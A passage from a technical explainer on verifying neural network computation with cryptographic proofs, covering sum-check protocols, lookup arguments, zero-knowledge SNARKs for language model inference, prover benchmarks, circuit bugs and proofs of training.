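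For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, sum-check takes 12 rounds with three numbers in each message. The prover's messages total less than 300 bytes if each number takes 8 bytes. For n × n matrices, the prover's extra work is proportional to n², whereas schoolbook multiplication takes n³ steps, so the relative overhead shrinks as the matrices grow. Freivalds' check adds even less work for the prover, but the verifier needs the full product. With Thaler's protocol, the server doesn't have to send the products from the middle of a network.

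### SafetyNets

Ghodsi and colleagues built SafetyNets, which combines Thaler's protocol for matrix products with a sum-check for squaring. It handles networks that use squaring as the activation function. These networks can't use max pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping the largest number in each small region, so they add up each region's numbers instead. The client applies the final softmax itself.

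The networks were small even for 2017. One had two convolutional layers (a type of linear layer for images) and one fully connected layer, and recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 99.4% accuracy. The other, for the TIMIT speech dataset, had three hidden layers of 2,000 units each and about 12 million weights. Ghodsi and colleagues put its accuracy at 75.22%, although their detailed results list an error of 25.7%, which would make the accuracy 74.3%. Networks with squaring did about as well as the same networks with ReLU.

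On the speech network, proving added about 5% to the server's running time. The client checked results 8 to 82 times faster than it could have run the network, and the two sides exchanged less than 8 kilobytes for a batch of 2,048 inputs. An incorrect batch passed with probability below 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion.

The client relies on large batches to save work. For each layer, it has to evaluate the extension of the weight matrix at one point, which takes about as much work as running the layer on one input. It does this once per batch, so it would save nothing on a single input. The client also has to know the weights, so it can't use this method with a provider that keeps its model secret.

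### Numbers that outgrow the field

SafetyNets avoids the network's high degree, but repeated squaring still produces large numbers. Ghodsi and colleagues stored fractions as integers by multiplying the inputs and weights by scaling factors and rounding the results. The table gives their measurements for a harder version of MNIST with random backgrounds, in the cases where the two factors were equal.

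| Scaling factor | Validation error | Largest value in the network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.8% | 4.0 × 10⁸ |
| 8 | 7.2% | 6.9 × 10¹¹ |
| 16 | 3.6% | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 32 | 3.7% | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 64 | 3.6% | 5.6 × 10²¹ |

With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the field can represent positive and negative numbers up to about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ in magnitude. A factor of 16 keeps the values within this range, but a factor of 32 makes some of them too large. This limit did not reduce accuracy here, because accuracy had stopped improving once the factor reached 16.

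Doubling the scaling factor s makes the largest value about 2,000 times larger, because the output grows as s¹¹ and 2¹¹ is 2,048. The first matrix product multiplies a scaled input by a scaled weight, so its results grow as s². Squaring them gives s⁴, the second matrix product s⁵, the second squaring s¹⁰ and the last matrix product s¹¹.

A third squaring layer raises the exponent of s to 23. With s = 16, that adds 92 bits to every output, more than a 61-bit field can hold. The speech network has three squaring layers, and Ghodsi and colleagues used p = 2¹²⁷ − 1 for it. With 32 squaring layers, one output would need about 52 billion bits, or more than 6 gigabytes.

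Ordinary software prevents this by rounding after every layer. Later systems use lookup arguments to prove that the rounding was done correctly, by checking that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

### Polynomial networks since CryptoNets

CryptoNets, an earlier system from 2016, ran neural networks on encrypted images to protect privacy and, like SafetyNets, had to use squaring and sum pooling. In a rough comparison by Ghodsi and colleagues, a CryptoNets client needed about 600 seconds for a batch of 4,096 digits, mostly for encryption, while a SafetyNets client needed less than 10 seconds.

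Research on encrypted data has continued to improve polynomial networks, which verifiers could also use. *A Training Framework for Optimal and Stable Training of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) reports 89% accuracy with degree-2 activations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes. With degree 4 or 8, accuracy rose to 91%, matching the same network with ordinary ReLU activations.

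Deep polynomial networks are harder to train because multiplying two large values gives a larger one, and this compounds across layers. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* limits how much each layer can add to its input, which allowed training with almost 200 layers. Its largest model reached 85.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes of photographs, matching a comparable model with ordinary activations.

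That model still normalises its values. A fully polynomial version instead uses fixed averages collected during training, so running the network takes only additions and multiplications. This lowered the accuracy of a convolutional model from 83.9% to 82.7%. The accuracy of a smaller model that uses attention fell further, from 80.9% to 78.0%.

Other results for transformers are weaker. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) replaced the activations in a small image transformer with polynomials of degree 2 and 3, and accuracy dropped significantly. Most of the drop disappeared when the first stage, which turns image patches into tokens, kept its usual activation. In *Kernel-Based ReLU Approximation for Homomorphic Encryption-Compatible Privacy-preserving Deep Learning Models* (2026), a transformer that used squaring as its activation reached only 65.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 38.1% on CIFAR-100, which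 has 100 classes. Higher-degree polynomials did no better.

All of these are image models, and *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* leaves language models to future work. Even a good polynomial language model would help only if a provider were willing to train and serve it. A customer who wants to check an existing model needs a proof that covers its activations.

Polynomials can also take more work to prove than the functions they replace. *NanoZK* (2026), a proof system for language models, compares a degree-7 approximation of GELU with a lookup table. For inputs between −6 and 6, the seventh power can reach about 280,000, so the prover has to handle much larger numbers. The lookup table required fewer constraints, which are the equations the prover must show hold.

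### Outsourcing only the linear layers

The verifier can also leave the activations out of the proof and compute them itself. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) puts the verifier in an enclave on the server. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and can sign a statement identifying the program it is running.

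For each linear layer, the enclave sends the inputs to an untrusted GPU, which multiplies them by the layer's weights and returns the product. The enclave checks the product with Freivalds' method, using a secret random vector that it has already multiplied by the weights. It then applies the activation, rounds the results and sends them to the GPU for the next layer. In VGG16, an image recognition network, the non-linear steps are only about 1.5% of the computation on one processor thread.

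Because the enclave rounds after every layer, the numbers don't grow as the network gets deeper. Tramèr and Boneh used a scaling factor of 2⁸ and a prime just below 2²⁴, which reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. For a network of 50 layers, an incorrect result had less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of passing.

The enclave processed 6 to 20 times as many inputs per second as it could without the GPU. An unprotected GPU would have processed at least 50 times as many, so the protection still reduced performance considerably. The enclave can also hide the inputs from the GPU by adding random numbers to them and subtracting their effect afterwards.

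Slalom requires trusting the enclave's manufacturer, and researchers had already found several attacks on Intel's version by 2018. It also moves more than 50 megabytes between the enclave and the GPU for each image, which is acceptable inside one machine but would be slow over the internet. Maverick, by Merbaum and colleagues, gives the enclave's job to the client. This avoids trusting special hardware but requires the client to receive the intermediate values.

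### Exact proofs and approximate chips

Sum-check tests whether two numbers are exactly equal, but GPUs round their results, so a long sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.00 after each step, because 1.004 rounds to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

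A GPU splits each sum among many processors, and the split can vary with the chip, the software and the number of requests it is handling. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that NVIDIA's matrix units also round in undocumented ways that differ between generations. These tiny differences can change which token a language model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer can then change too. The paper cites tests of one model in 12 configurations, with the model always choosing the most likely token. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens.

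One remedy is to make different chips produce identical results. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of every addition in the linear layers and avoided the matrix units. Three types of NVIDIA GPU then gave identical bits in all seven test cases, and the method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than the best earlier one. But attention and normalisation still use the ordinary software, which may vary between chips. They also found that one model's standard prompt is a source of false alarms because it contains the current date, so identical requests on different days had different inputs.

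If results are reproducible, a verifier can re-run a job and require an exact match. *DiFR* (2025) points out that this works only if both sides use the same device and software, and that comparisons between providers still need a statistical test. *TAO* (2025) instead sets a tolerance for each type of operation, based on theoretical limits and measured errors, and settles disputes by checking a single operation.

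Even if a computation is reproducible, a prover working over a finite field still has to prove how the chip rounded every operation, which adds a lot of work. The usual alternative is to quantise the model and prove the integer version exactly, but the proof then covers a slightly different computation from the one the GPU normally runs.

### Sum-check with a tolerance

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025; presented at EUROCRYPT 2026) changes the sum-check protocol itself so that it works with real or complex numbers. The verifier accepts two values if they differ by no more than a tolerance, which starts at δ and halves in every round. The larger the error Δ in the prover's original claim is relative to δ, the more likely the verifier is to reject.

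Allowing a tolerance gives the prover a new way to cheat. In exact sum-check, a false message helps the prover only if it matches the honest one at the verifier's random point. With a tolerance, a near match also helps, and the prover can reduce its error a little in every round.

For example, g = 2xy + 3x + y over the real numbers has a correct total of 10, and the random challenges are between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.01, the prover claims 10.4, so the error Δ is 0.4. The prover sends 8.4x + 1 instead of 8x + 1. If the first challenge is 0.1, the result is 1.84 instead of 1.8, and the error drops to 0.04. The prover then sends 1.24y + 0.3 instead of 1.2y + 0.3. If the second challenge is 0.05, the error drops to 0.002. The final tolerance is δ/4, or 0.0025, so the verifier accepts a total that is wrong by 40 times δ.

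This strategy works about 4% of the time. With a tolerance 1,000 times smaller, it would work about once in 12,000 attempts. To bound such attacks in general, Bitan and colleagues use results on how often a polynomial can be small if it is large somewhere. The bounds are better when the challenges are complex numbers spaced evenly around the unit circle (those at distance 1 from zero).

The verifier and the prover need enough precision to keep ordinary rounding errors well below the errors the check is meant to catch. For real numbers, the bound of Bitan and colleagues requires extra bits roughly in proportion to the number of variables times the degree.

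Gradual cheating is a bigger problem when there is no live verifier. The Fiat–Shamir transform makes a protocol non-interactive by replacing each random challenge with a hash of the messages so far. Anyone can then check the proof, but the prover can try many versions of a message until the hash gives a convenient challenge. Over the complex numbers, an interactive protocol with r rounds and soundness error ε has an error of roughly ε^(2/r) in each round. For 40 rounds and ε = 2⁻¹²⁰, the error per round is as high as 2⁻⁶, or 1 in 64. A regulator that wanted a proof to show to a court would therefore need much higher precision than one that questioned the prover directly.

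### Approximate proofs for whole circuits

Bitan and colleagues left the extension to GKR for future work, and *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) has since provided it. The protocol has two thresholds, Δ₀ and Δ. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose answer is within Δ₀ of the exact one, and with high probability it rejects an answer that is wrong by more than Δ. It may accept or reject an answer whose error is between the two.

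Das and colleagues had to change how GKR combines two claims about the same layer. A random point on the line through two points on the unit circle usually lies off the circle, where their bounds on small polynomials don't apply. They therefore label positions with roots of unity, which are evenly spaced points on the circle. In the simplest case, the labels are 1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. The verifier keeps both points and combines the claimed values a and b into a + λb, where λ is a random root of unity. The prover must send a and b before it learns λ, so it can't choose errors in them that cancel.

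The thresholds for the layers also have to be set together, because an error can shrink in every round. A mistake in the output must start out large enough to still be detectable at the input. Das and colleagues begin with the tolerance of the last check, at the input layer, and work back to the output, calculating at each step how large an error must be for the next check to catch it.

Once the prover has accurate values for all the gates in a circuit with S gates, it can produce its messages in a number of operations proportional to S log S. One version also hides a private part of the input, which could include a model's weights.

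The required precision is far beyond that of AI chips, which usually work with 32 bits or fewer, and it grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. For 100 layers, a billion gates and a one-in-a-billion chance of error, the main term in the bound is about 125,000 bits, if we take its unknown constant factor to be 1. An honest prover's answer would have to be that many bits more precise than the errors the verifier wants to rule out. A better analysis might lower this upper bound, but an ordinary GPU result would not meet the condition for guaranteed acceptance.

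The protocol still requires a circuit made of additions and multiplications. It could check a polynomial network without quantising it, but not one that uses ReLU or softmax.

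## Proving inference by an ordinary network

Layer-by-layer protocols can check additions and multiplications, but ordinary language models also use GELU, softmax and normalisation. In current proof systems, the server computes these steps as usual, then proves that each result matches a table of correct answers. Most of these systems produce a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), a short proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the server.

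Before serving requests, the provider quantises the model and commits to its weights. For each request, it proves the matrix products by sum-check and the other operations by table lookups, and it opens the commitments at the points that sum-check requires.

### Quantising the model

Finite fields contain only integers, so the provider first has to replace the model's fractions. According to Lagrange, the company behind a proof system called DeepProve, the provider exports the model in a standard file format, along with some sample inputs. DeepProve uses the samples to quantise the model and generates the keys that the prover and verifier need.

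Suppose a layer computes 0.5 × 1.3 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.47. With a scaling factor of 10, the weights become 5 and −3 and the inputs become 13 and 6, so the quantised layer computes 65 − 18 = 47. This result stands for 0.47 because the weights and the inputs were each multiplied by 10. The server then divides by 10 and rounds down to 4, which stands for 0.4. Without this step, the numbers would grow with every layer, as they did in SafetyNets.

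No low-degree polynomial can round a number, but the server can supply the quotient and remainder as extra values. To divide 47 by 10 and round down, for example, it supplies the quotient 4 and the remainder 7. The equation 47 = 10 × 4 + 7 has degree 1, so sum-check can verify it. The server must also use a lookup to prove that both the quotient and the remainder lie between 0 and 9.

### Committing to the weights

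Sum-check reduces each matrix product to a claim about the extension of the weight matrix at one random point. A client that knows the weights can check this claim itself. If the weights are secret, the provider has to prove the claim using its commitment to them.

In the earlier example, the matrix A had rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the remaining claim was that its extension equals 9 at the point (2, 4). Both sides agree on two group elements, g and h, for which nobody knows what power of g equals h. The provider commits to the rows by publishing C₁ = g¹h² and C₂ = g³h⁴. It can then open the commitment at (2, 4) as follows:

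1. At x = 2, the extension combines the rows with weights −1 and 2. The provider computes this combination and sends (5, 6).
2. The client combines the commitments in the same way and gets C₁⁻¹ × C₂² = g⁵h⁶. The exponents match (5, 6), so the provider must have used the rows it committed to.
3. At y = 4, the column weights are −3 and 4. The client computes 5 × (−3) + 6 × 4 = 9 and accepts the claim.

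zkLLM, a 2024 proof system for language models, uses commitments of this type. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the provider publishes 4,096 group elements, and an opening involves 4,096 numbers instead of all 16.8 million weights. Other systems use hashes. They encode the data, hash the pieces in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is the commitment.

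The provider can use the same commitment for every request. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, mention "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model but serves users a biased one. A client can detect this by comparing commitments with the auditor.

For each request, the provider also commits to the witness, which consists of all the intermediate values it needs for the proof, including activations, quotients and remainders.

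### How a lookup argument works

Suppose a network uses GELU with a scaling factor of 10. The provider and client agree on a table of correct values. A real table would have a row for every possible input, but four rows are enough for an example.

| Input | Output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −2 | GELU(−1) ≈ −0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | GELU(0) = 0 |
| 10 | 8 | GELU(1) ≈ 0.84 |
| 20 | 20 | GELU(2) ≈ 1.95 |

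The network applies GELU to the numbers 10, 0 and 10, and the server claims that the outputs are 8, 0 and 8. The server commits to these three input-output pairs and to the number of times it used each row (0, 1, 2 and 0).

The client picks a random number β and merges each pair into a single number, the input plus β times the output. With β = 3, the rows of the table become −16, 0, 34 and 80, and the server's pairs become 34, 0 and 34. The client then picks another random number, α, and compares two totals. The first adds up 1/(α − v) for each of the server's merged pairs v. The second does the same for the rows of the table, multiplying each term by the number of times the server used that row.

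With α = 5 and p = 97, 1/(5 − 34) is 10 and 1/5 is 39. The server's pairs add up to 10 + 39 + 10 = 59, and the table adds up to 39 + 2 × 10 = 59, so the client accepts. If the server had claimed 9 as the last output, that pair would have merged into 37. Since 1/(5 − 37) is 3, the server's pairs would have added up to 52, and the client would have rejected the claim.

The server must commit to the pairs before it knows β, because different pairs can give the same number. With β = 3, the false pair (7, 9) also gives 34. The server must also commit to the row counts before it knows α, or it could adjust them to make the totals match. The client can verify both totals with sum-check, without seeing the individual pairs.

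### Softmax and normalisation

Softmax takes the exponential of every attention score. Subtracting the same number from all the scores doesn't change the result, so the server can subtract the largest one and work only with exponentials of the form e⁻ᵈ, where d is zero or positive. If d is a 16-bit number, a single lookup table would need 65,536 rows. The server can instead write d as 256a + b, look up e^(−256a) and e⁻ᵇ in two tables of 256 rows each, and multiply the results.

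For the division, the server again supplies a quotient and a remainder. Suppose one exponential is 30, the total is 70, and the attention weight is scaled by 100. The server claims a weight of 42 and a remainder of 60, and proves that 30 × 100 = 70 × 42 + 60. Lookups show that 60 and 69 − 60 are not negative, so the remainder lies between 0 and 69.

Normalisation involves a square root, which is just as easy to check. To prove that the square root of 78 rounds down to 8, the server shows that 78 − 64 and 80 − 78 are not negative, which means that 78 is at least 8² and less than 9². None of these functions is a low-degree polynomial, but the server only has to prove that its answer satisfies a few low-degree equations and range checks.

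The number of lookups is a problem for long prompts because every attention score needs at least one. In a model with 32 heads in each of 32 layers, a 1,024-token prompt gives about 537 million scores, and doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples that number.

### From one forward pass to a whole answer

After working back through all the layers, the provider opens its commitments at the points that sum-check reached. It can merge many openings into a few larger ones to save time. The Fiat–Shamir transform then turns the exchange into a single non-interactive proof.

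*NanoZK* produces a separate proof for each transformer layer, and the size of each proof doesn't depend on the size of the model. A client can check these proofs independently, but must check all of them to be sure of the answer.

A language model runs a forward pass for every token it generates. Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 500. If the provider proved each step from scratch, the proofs would cover about 625,000 token positions, because each proof would include all the earlier tokens. DeepProve and zkAgent avoid this by proving the whole sequence at once, which covers only about 1,500 positions. The provider waits until the answer is complete, then runs the prompt and answer through the network together. Each token can only use information from the ones before it, so this single pass gives the scores for every next token. If the model always picks the token with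 the highest score, the proof has to show that every token in the answer had the highest score in its position.

### What zero knowledge adds

Without extra protection, the proofs gradually reveal the weights. In the example, the client learned that a combination of the two rows of A was (5, 6). If the next proof opens the commitment at x = 3, which multiplies the rows by −2 and 3, the client receives (7, 8) and can solve for both rows. With 4,096 rows, it would need 4,096 proofs, which a client that uses the service heavily would soon have.

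A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights by adding random numbers to the provider's messages in a way that still lets the client check them. The provider also multiplies each commitment by a random power of a third group element, so that nobody can guess a row and test the guess against the commitment. To prove that a protocol is zero-knowledge, cryptographers show that someone who knows the client's challenges in advance, but not the weights, could produce a conversation that looks just like a real one. The client therefore learns nothing about the weights from a real conversation that it couldn't have worked out on its own.

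The client still sees the model's answers and usually the shape of the network, which it needs to check the proof. Hiding the weights also lets the provider deceive the client in a different way. Xia and colleagues cite an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which the provider keeps the architecture and number of parameters of a large model but picks weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. The proof is still valid because the provider did run the model it committed to. To rule this out, someone the client trusts has to examine the weights behind the commitment.

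### The model in the proof and the model in use

The proof applies to the quantised model. If the provider answers customers with the original floating-point model, the two versions will sometimes choose different tokens. If they agree on each token with 99% probability, independently of the others, the chance that they agree on all of a 500-token answer is less than 1%. An honest provider would then be unable to prove most of its answers, so in practice it has to serve the quantised model.

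The customer then has to decide whether the quantised model is good enough. Xia and colleagues report that DeepProve's 12-bit integers closely preserve the output of small language models. A system from Attestable, an Israeli start-up, instead quantises only part of the computation. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, it converts matrix products to 8-bit integers but proves the non-linear steps in floating point.

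### How fast the provers are

The table lists the speeds developers have reported for their systems. The tests used different hardware, security levels and prompt lengths, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Hardware | Reported speed | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | 0.39 s |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | Server CPU | 21.8 seconds for about 32 tokens | 0.68 s |
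| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Server CPU | 174 tokens a minute | 0.34 s |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Server CPU | 86 tokens a minute | 0.70 s |
| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2 | Server CPU | Not given as a rate | 0.30 s |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | One H100 GPU | 53 tokens a second | 0.019 s |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One H100 GPU | 110 tokens a second | 0.009 s |

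Attestable's proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 mebibytes, much larger than zkLLM's, and a CPU can verify one in 157 to 648 milliseconds. The rate of 53 tokens a second is for a single sequence of 16,000 tokens, the longest the system can handle. The rate rises to 77 tokens a second with four sequences of 4,000 tokens each.

CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* reports Attestable's claim that its proofs keep both the model and sensitive data confidential. Outsiders have little way to check this. noze found that, as of August, Attestable had not named its proof system or published the parameters behind its claim of 100-bit security. It had also not given a total proving time, so the overhead of proving compared with ordinary serving is unclear.

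The estimated overhead of Attestable's proving depends on whether it is compared with a GPU serving one user or many. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, and a 31-billion-parameter model needs about 62 billion for each token. At a third of its top speed, the GPU could process about 5,400 tokens a second for many users at once, or about 100 times Attestable's rate. With only one user, it would have to read all 62 gigabytes of weights from memory for every token, which would limit it to about 54 tokens a second, and Attestable's proving would appear to have almost no overhead. Commercial providers process many requests together, so a 100-fold overhead is the more realistic estimate, provided that Attestable's proving speed really is 53 tokens a second.

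Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve as a zero-knowledge SNARK with which a provider can commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) reports a speed of 110 tokens a second, and Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If both figures describe the same test, ordinary serving would run at about 7,700 to 10,500 tokens a second. That is plausible for a GPU handling many tokens together, because Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

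Merbaum and colleagues quote 58.8 seconds for a 1,024-token prompt, or only about 17 tokens a second. One likely reason for the low rate is that part of the work depends on the size of the model and takes as long for a short job as for a long one.

The fastest systems do 70 to 95 times as much work to prove a computation as to run it. This is below the usual estimate of at least 1,000 times, which Anchuri and colleagues give, but it is still too much for proving every answer, since a provider with 10,000 GPUs would need at least 700,000 more.

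A provider could prove a random 1% of its answers instead of all of them, which would increase its computing needs by 70% to 95%. The customer would choose which answers to check after receiving them. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 300 answers, the customer would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, as long as it treated a missing proof as a failure.

Trusted hardware needs far less extra computation than proving inference does. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes drawbacks including proprietary designs, limited memory and attacks that extract secrets from signals such as timing. NVIDIA's security guarantee for the H100 also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze, and the owner of a data centre is well placed to attempt one.

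### Where the time and memory go

Xia and colleagues ran several open-source provers and timed each stage. For one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, zkLLM took 33.6 seconds with 1,024 tokens and 47.8 seconds with 2,048. Opening the commitments took about 12 seconds in both cases. The time to compute the witness rose from about 11 seconds to 21, largely because the number of attention scores grows quickly with prompt length. All 32 layers would take about 25 minutes at the longer length. This is nearly twice the time zkLLM's developers reported for a larger model, but Xia and colleagues used a different version of the code and a different type of A100.

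The breakdown of time differs in other systems. On a GPU, DeepProve's commitments took 18% to 25% of the time and its openings only 5% to 9%. Lookups and their related sum-checks took much of the rest. In Expander, a GKR-based prover, sum-checks took more than 80% of the time for one transformer block.

These differences make provers hard to speed up. Xia and colleagues cite a GPU system that makes sum-check about eight times faster but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, because commitments then become the slowest part. They also tried four software optimizations on zkLLM. Some helped, but others slowed it down, and the total time fell only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

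Part of the overhead comes from the arithmetic. AI chips have matrix units for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. Multiplying two of these takes many smaller operations, and most GPU provers don't use the matrix units. Newer systems use smaller finite fields, with numbers of 31 to 64 bits, and some have started to run this arithmetic on the matrix units.

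A proof can fail because the prover runs out of memory. The prover needs every intermediate value in the network, and it stores most of them in a larger format than the model does. DeepProve's 270-million-parameter model takes up about half a gigabyte in 16-bit numbers, but proving 64 tokens required 60 gigabytes of main memory, and proving 1,024 tokens required 260. A 7-billion-parameter model failed in every configuration that Xia and colleagues tried. zkLLM can handle larger models because it works on one layer at a time.

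For one transformer block, switching from elliptic-curve commitments to hash-based ones reduced the prover's time by about a third and the verifier's by about 60%, but made the proof about seven times larger, at 6.56 megabytes. Some of the speedup may come from the smaller field that the hash-based version used.

### Errors in proof circuits

A proof shows only that the server's values satisfy the equations in the circuit. If the programmer leaves out an equation, a false result can pass even though the cryptography works.

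In the rounding example, the server had to prove that 47 divided by 10 is 4, with a remainder of 7. If the programmer checked the remainder's range but not the quotient's, the server could claim a quotient of 53 and a remainder of 2. This satisfies the equation, because 10 × 53 + 2 = 532, which is 47 modulo 97. The remainder is also in range, so the client would accept 53 instead of 4. An honest server would never produce these values, so ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the mistake.

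Security researchers call such a circuit under-constrained, and they have found many examples in real proof systems. Xia and colleagues found a related problem in the version of zkLLM that they tested. The program rejected truncated inputs, corrupted activations and shortened weight files, but it didn't tie the values of the weights to the claim it was proving. When the researchers changed the weights, the proof still passed. The flaw was in the code, not the underlying protocol, but a customer could not have relied on that code to detect a substituted model.

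Clients therefore have to trust the verification software as well as the mathematics. Anthropic has published the code for FlashProve, which lets other people look for missing equations. It also cites formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof about the software, as a reason to trust the system.

### Checking random paths

Anchuri and colleagues propose a test that requires much less computation and doesn't prove every step. The server runs the network normally and commits to all its activations with a Merkle tree. The client then picks a random neuron in the output layer. The server opens that neuron's activation and those of every neuron feeding into it, and the client recomputes the value with the correct weights. If the values match, the client picks one of the neurons that fed into it and repeats the check, working back to the input.

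Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2. In the correct model, the first hidden neuron adds them, and the first output adds the two hidden values. The server runs a different model and commits to hidden values of 4 and 1 and a first output of 5. The client checks this output first, and it passes because 4 + 1 = 5. The client then checks the first hidden neuron, which should be 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 4, and rejects the answer.

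Checking individual neurons at random isn't enough. Anchuri and colleagues found that differences between models typically appear only in the later layers, so a random neuron from an early layer would probably pass even if the server had run a different model. A path includes a neuron from every layer and ends at the input, which the server can't change.

They tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. When they compared models that behave very differently, the test detected the substitution every time. It also detected all their attempts to forge activations that would lead to a chosen wrong answer. These attempts used methods such as gradient descent, which adjusts the values step by step to reduce the mismatch.

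The server's extra work drops from minutes to milliseconds, because it only hashes the activations and opens a few of them. The proofs are somewhat larger than SNARK proofs. They also reveal weights and activations, so a developer with a secret model couldn't use this version of the test.

The guarantee is also weaker. Anchuri and colleagues call it "other-model soundness", meaning that the client can detect a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the right one, but might miss a close match such as a lightly quantised copy. They conjecture that forging the activations in other ways is also hard, but have not proved it.

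A server that runs the right model but changes a single activation could be difficult to catch. If it computes everything after that point correctly, only one neuron is inconsistent with its inputs. In a fully connected layer of 4,096 neurons, a random path goes through that neuron with probability 1/4,096, so checking 1,000 paths would find it only about 22% of the time. A SNARK would almost certainly reject the answer, because its proof covers every neuron.

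The path test is more useful when the client makes many requests or can punish a provider it catches. If each path has a 10% chance of exposing a certain kind of cheating, 50 paths have a more than 99% chance of exposing it. With a penalty, even a small chance of detection can be enough to deter cheating. If a provider saves one cent by using a cheaper model for an answer, and the client catches it 1% of the time, cheating loses money on average when the penalty is more than one dollar.

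## Checking a training run

A proof of inference covers one pass through a network, but a training run makes hundreds of thousands of forward and backward passes. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) defines a proof of training as a proof that a public training algorithm, run on a committed dataset, produces a committed model. Its system covers decision trees and can use the finished model to check all the trees in parallel, without repeating the training. No equivalent is known for neural networks, so most systems prove the individual training steps.

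### What the proof has to bind together

A commitment to the dataset is not enough, because the final weights also depend on the order in which the developer uses the data. In the earlier model with a single weight w, each training step at a learning rate of 0.1 replaces w with w − 0.2x(wx − t), where x is the input and t is the target. If w starts at 1 and the developer trains on the (x, t) pairs (2, 3) and then (1, 2), the weight goes from 1 to 1.4 and then to 1.52. In the opposite order, it goes from 1 to 1.2 and then to 1.44.

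A proof of training therefore has to cover all of the following:

- The starting weights, so that the developer can't hide earlier training in them.
- The data and their order.
- Random seeds, which shuffle the data and set any other random choices in the program. A developer free to choose the seeds could repeat the run many times and keep the result it liked best. The verifier can prevent this by supplying a random number after the developer has committed to the data and code.
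- Every forward and backward pass.
- Every optimiser update. Adam, a common optimiser, adjusts each weight using two running averages of its past gradients. The state between steps is therefore three numbers per weight, and the developer must commit to all three.
- The final weights.

A commitment after every step means the next step starts from fixed numbers, so the polynomial degree doesn't build up as it did with homomorphic MACs.

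The forward pass needs the same sum-checks and lookups as inference, but the backward pass also has to go back through each activation function. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, handle ReLU by having the prover supply the absolute value a of each input z, and a bit s that is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. The equations are then:

- z = a(2s − 1)
- output = as
- gradient passed back = gradient received × s

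For z = −3, a is 3 and s is 0, so the output is 0 and a gradient of 5 from the next layer becomes 0. For z = 3, s is 1, so the output is 3 and the gradient stays 5. These equations have degree 2, and range checks confirm that a and s are valid.

### Folding the steps into one certificate

After a million steps, the developer would have a million proofs, which could be combined recursively. The proof for step 2 shows that the step was computed correctly from the weights committed to in step 1, and that the verifier's program would accept the proof for step 1. The proof for step 3 does the same for step 2, and so on, so the last proof covers the entire run.

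Running the verifier's program inside a proof takes a lot of computation. The chapter *Composition and Recursion* describes a newer method, folding, which merges the claims and delays verification until the end.

Suppose the prover claims that 2 × 3 = 6 in one step and 4 × 5 = 20 in the next. It commits to these numbers and to the cross term, 2 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 22. The verifier then picks a random number, say 10, and both sides merge the claims:

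- First factor: 2 + 10 × 4 = 42
- Second factor: 3 + 10 × 5 = 53
- Product: 6 + 10 × 22 + 100 × 20 = 2,226

Since 42 × 53 is 2,226, both claims hold, and the verifier needs to check only one product. A prover that falsely claimed 4 × 5 = 21 could still have reached 2,226 by giving the cross term as 12, but only if it had guessed the number 10 in advance. The merged claim is also a product, so the prover can fold a third claim into it, then a fourth. Real systems fold all the equations for a training step at once.

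Most schemes of this kind have a security proof only for computations of constant depth, and the case for longer chains relies on heuristic arguments (Campanelli, Fiore and Pancholi, 2025). A developer can shorten the chain by combining proofs in groups. With groups of 1,000, two levels are enough for a million steps.

### Proving every step

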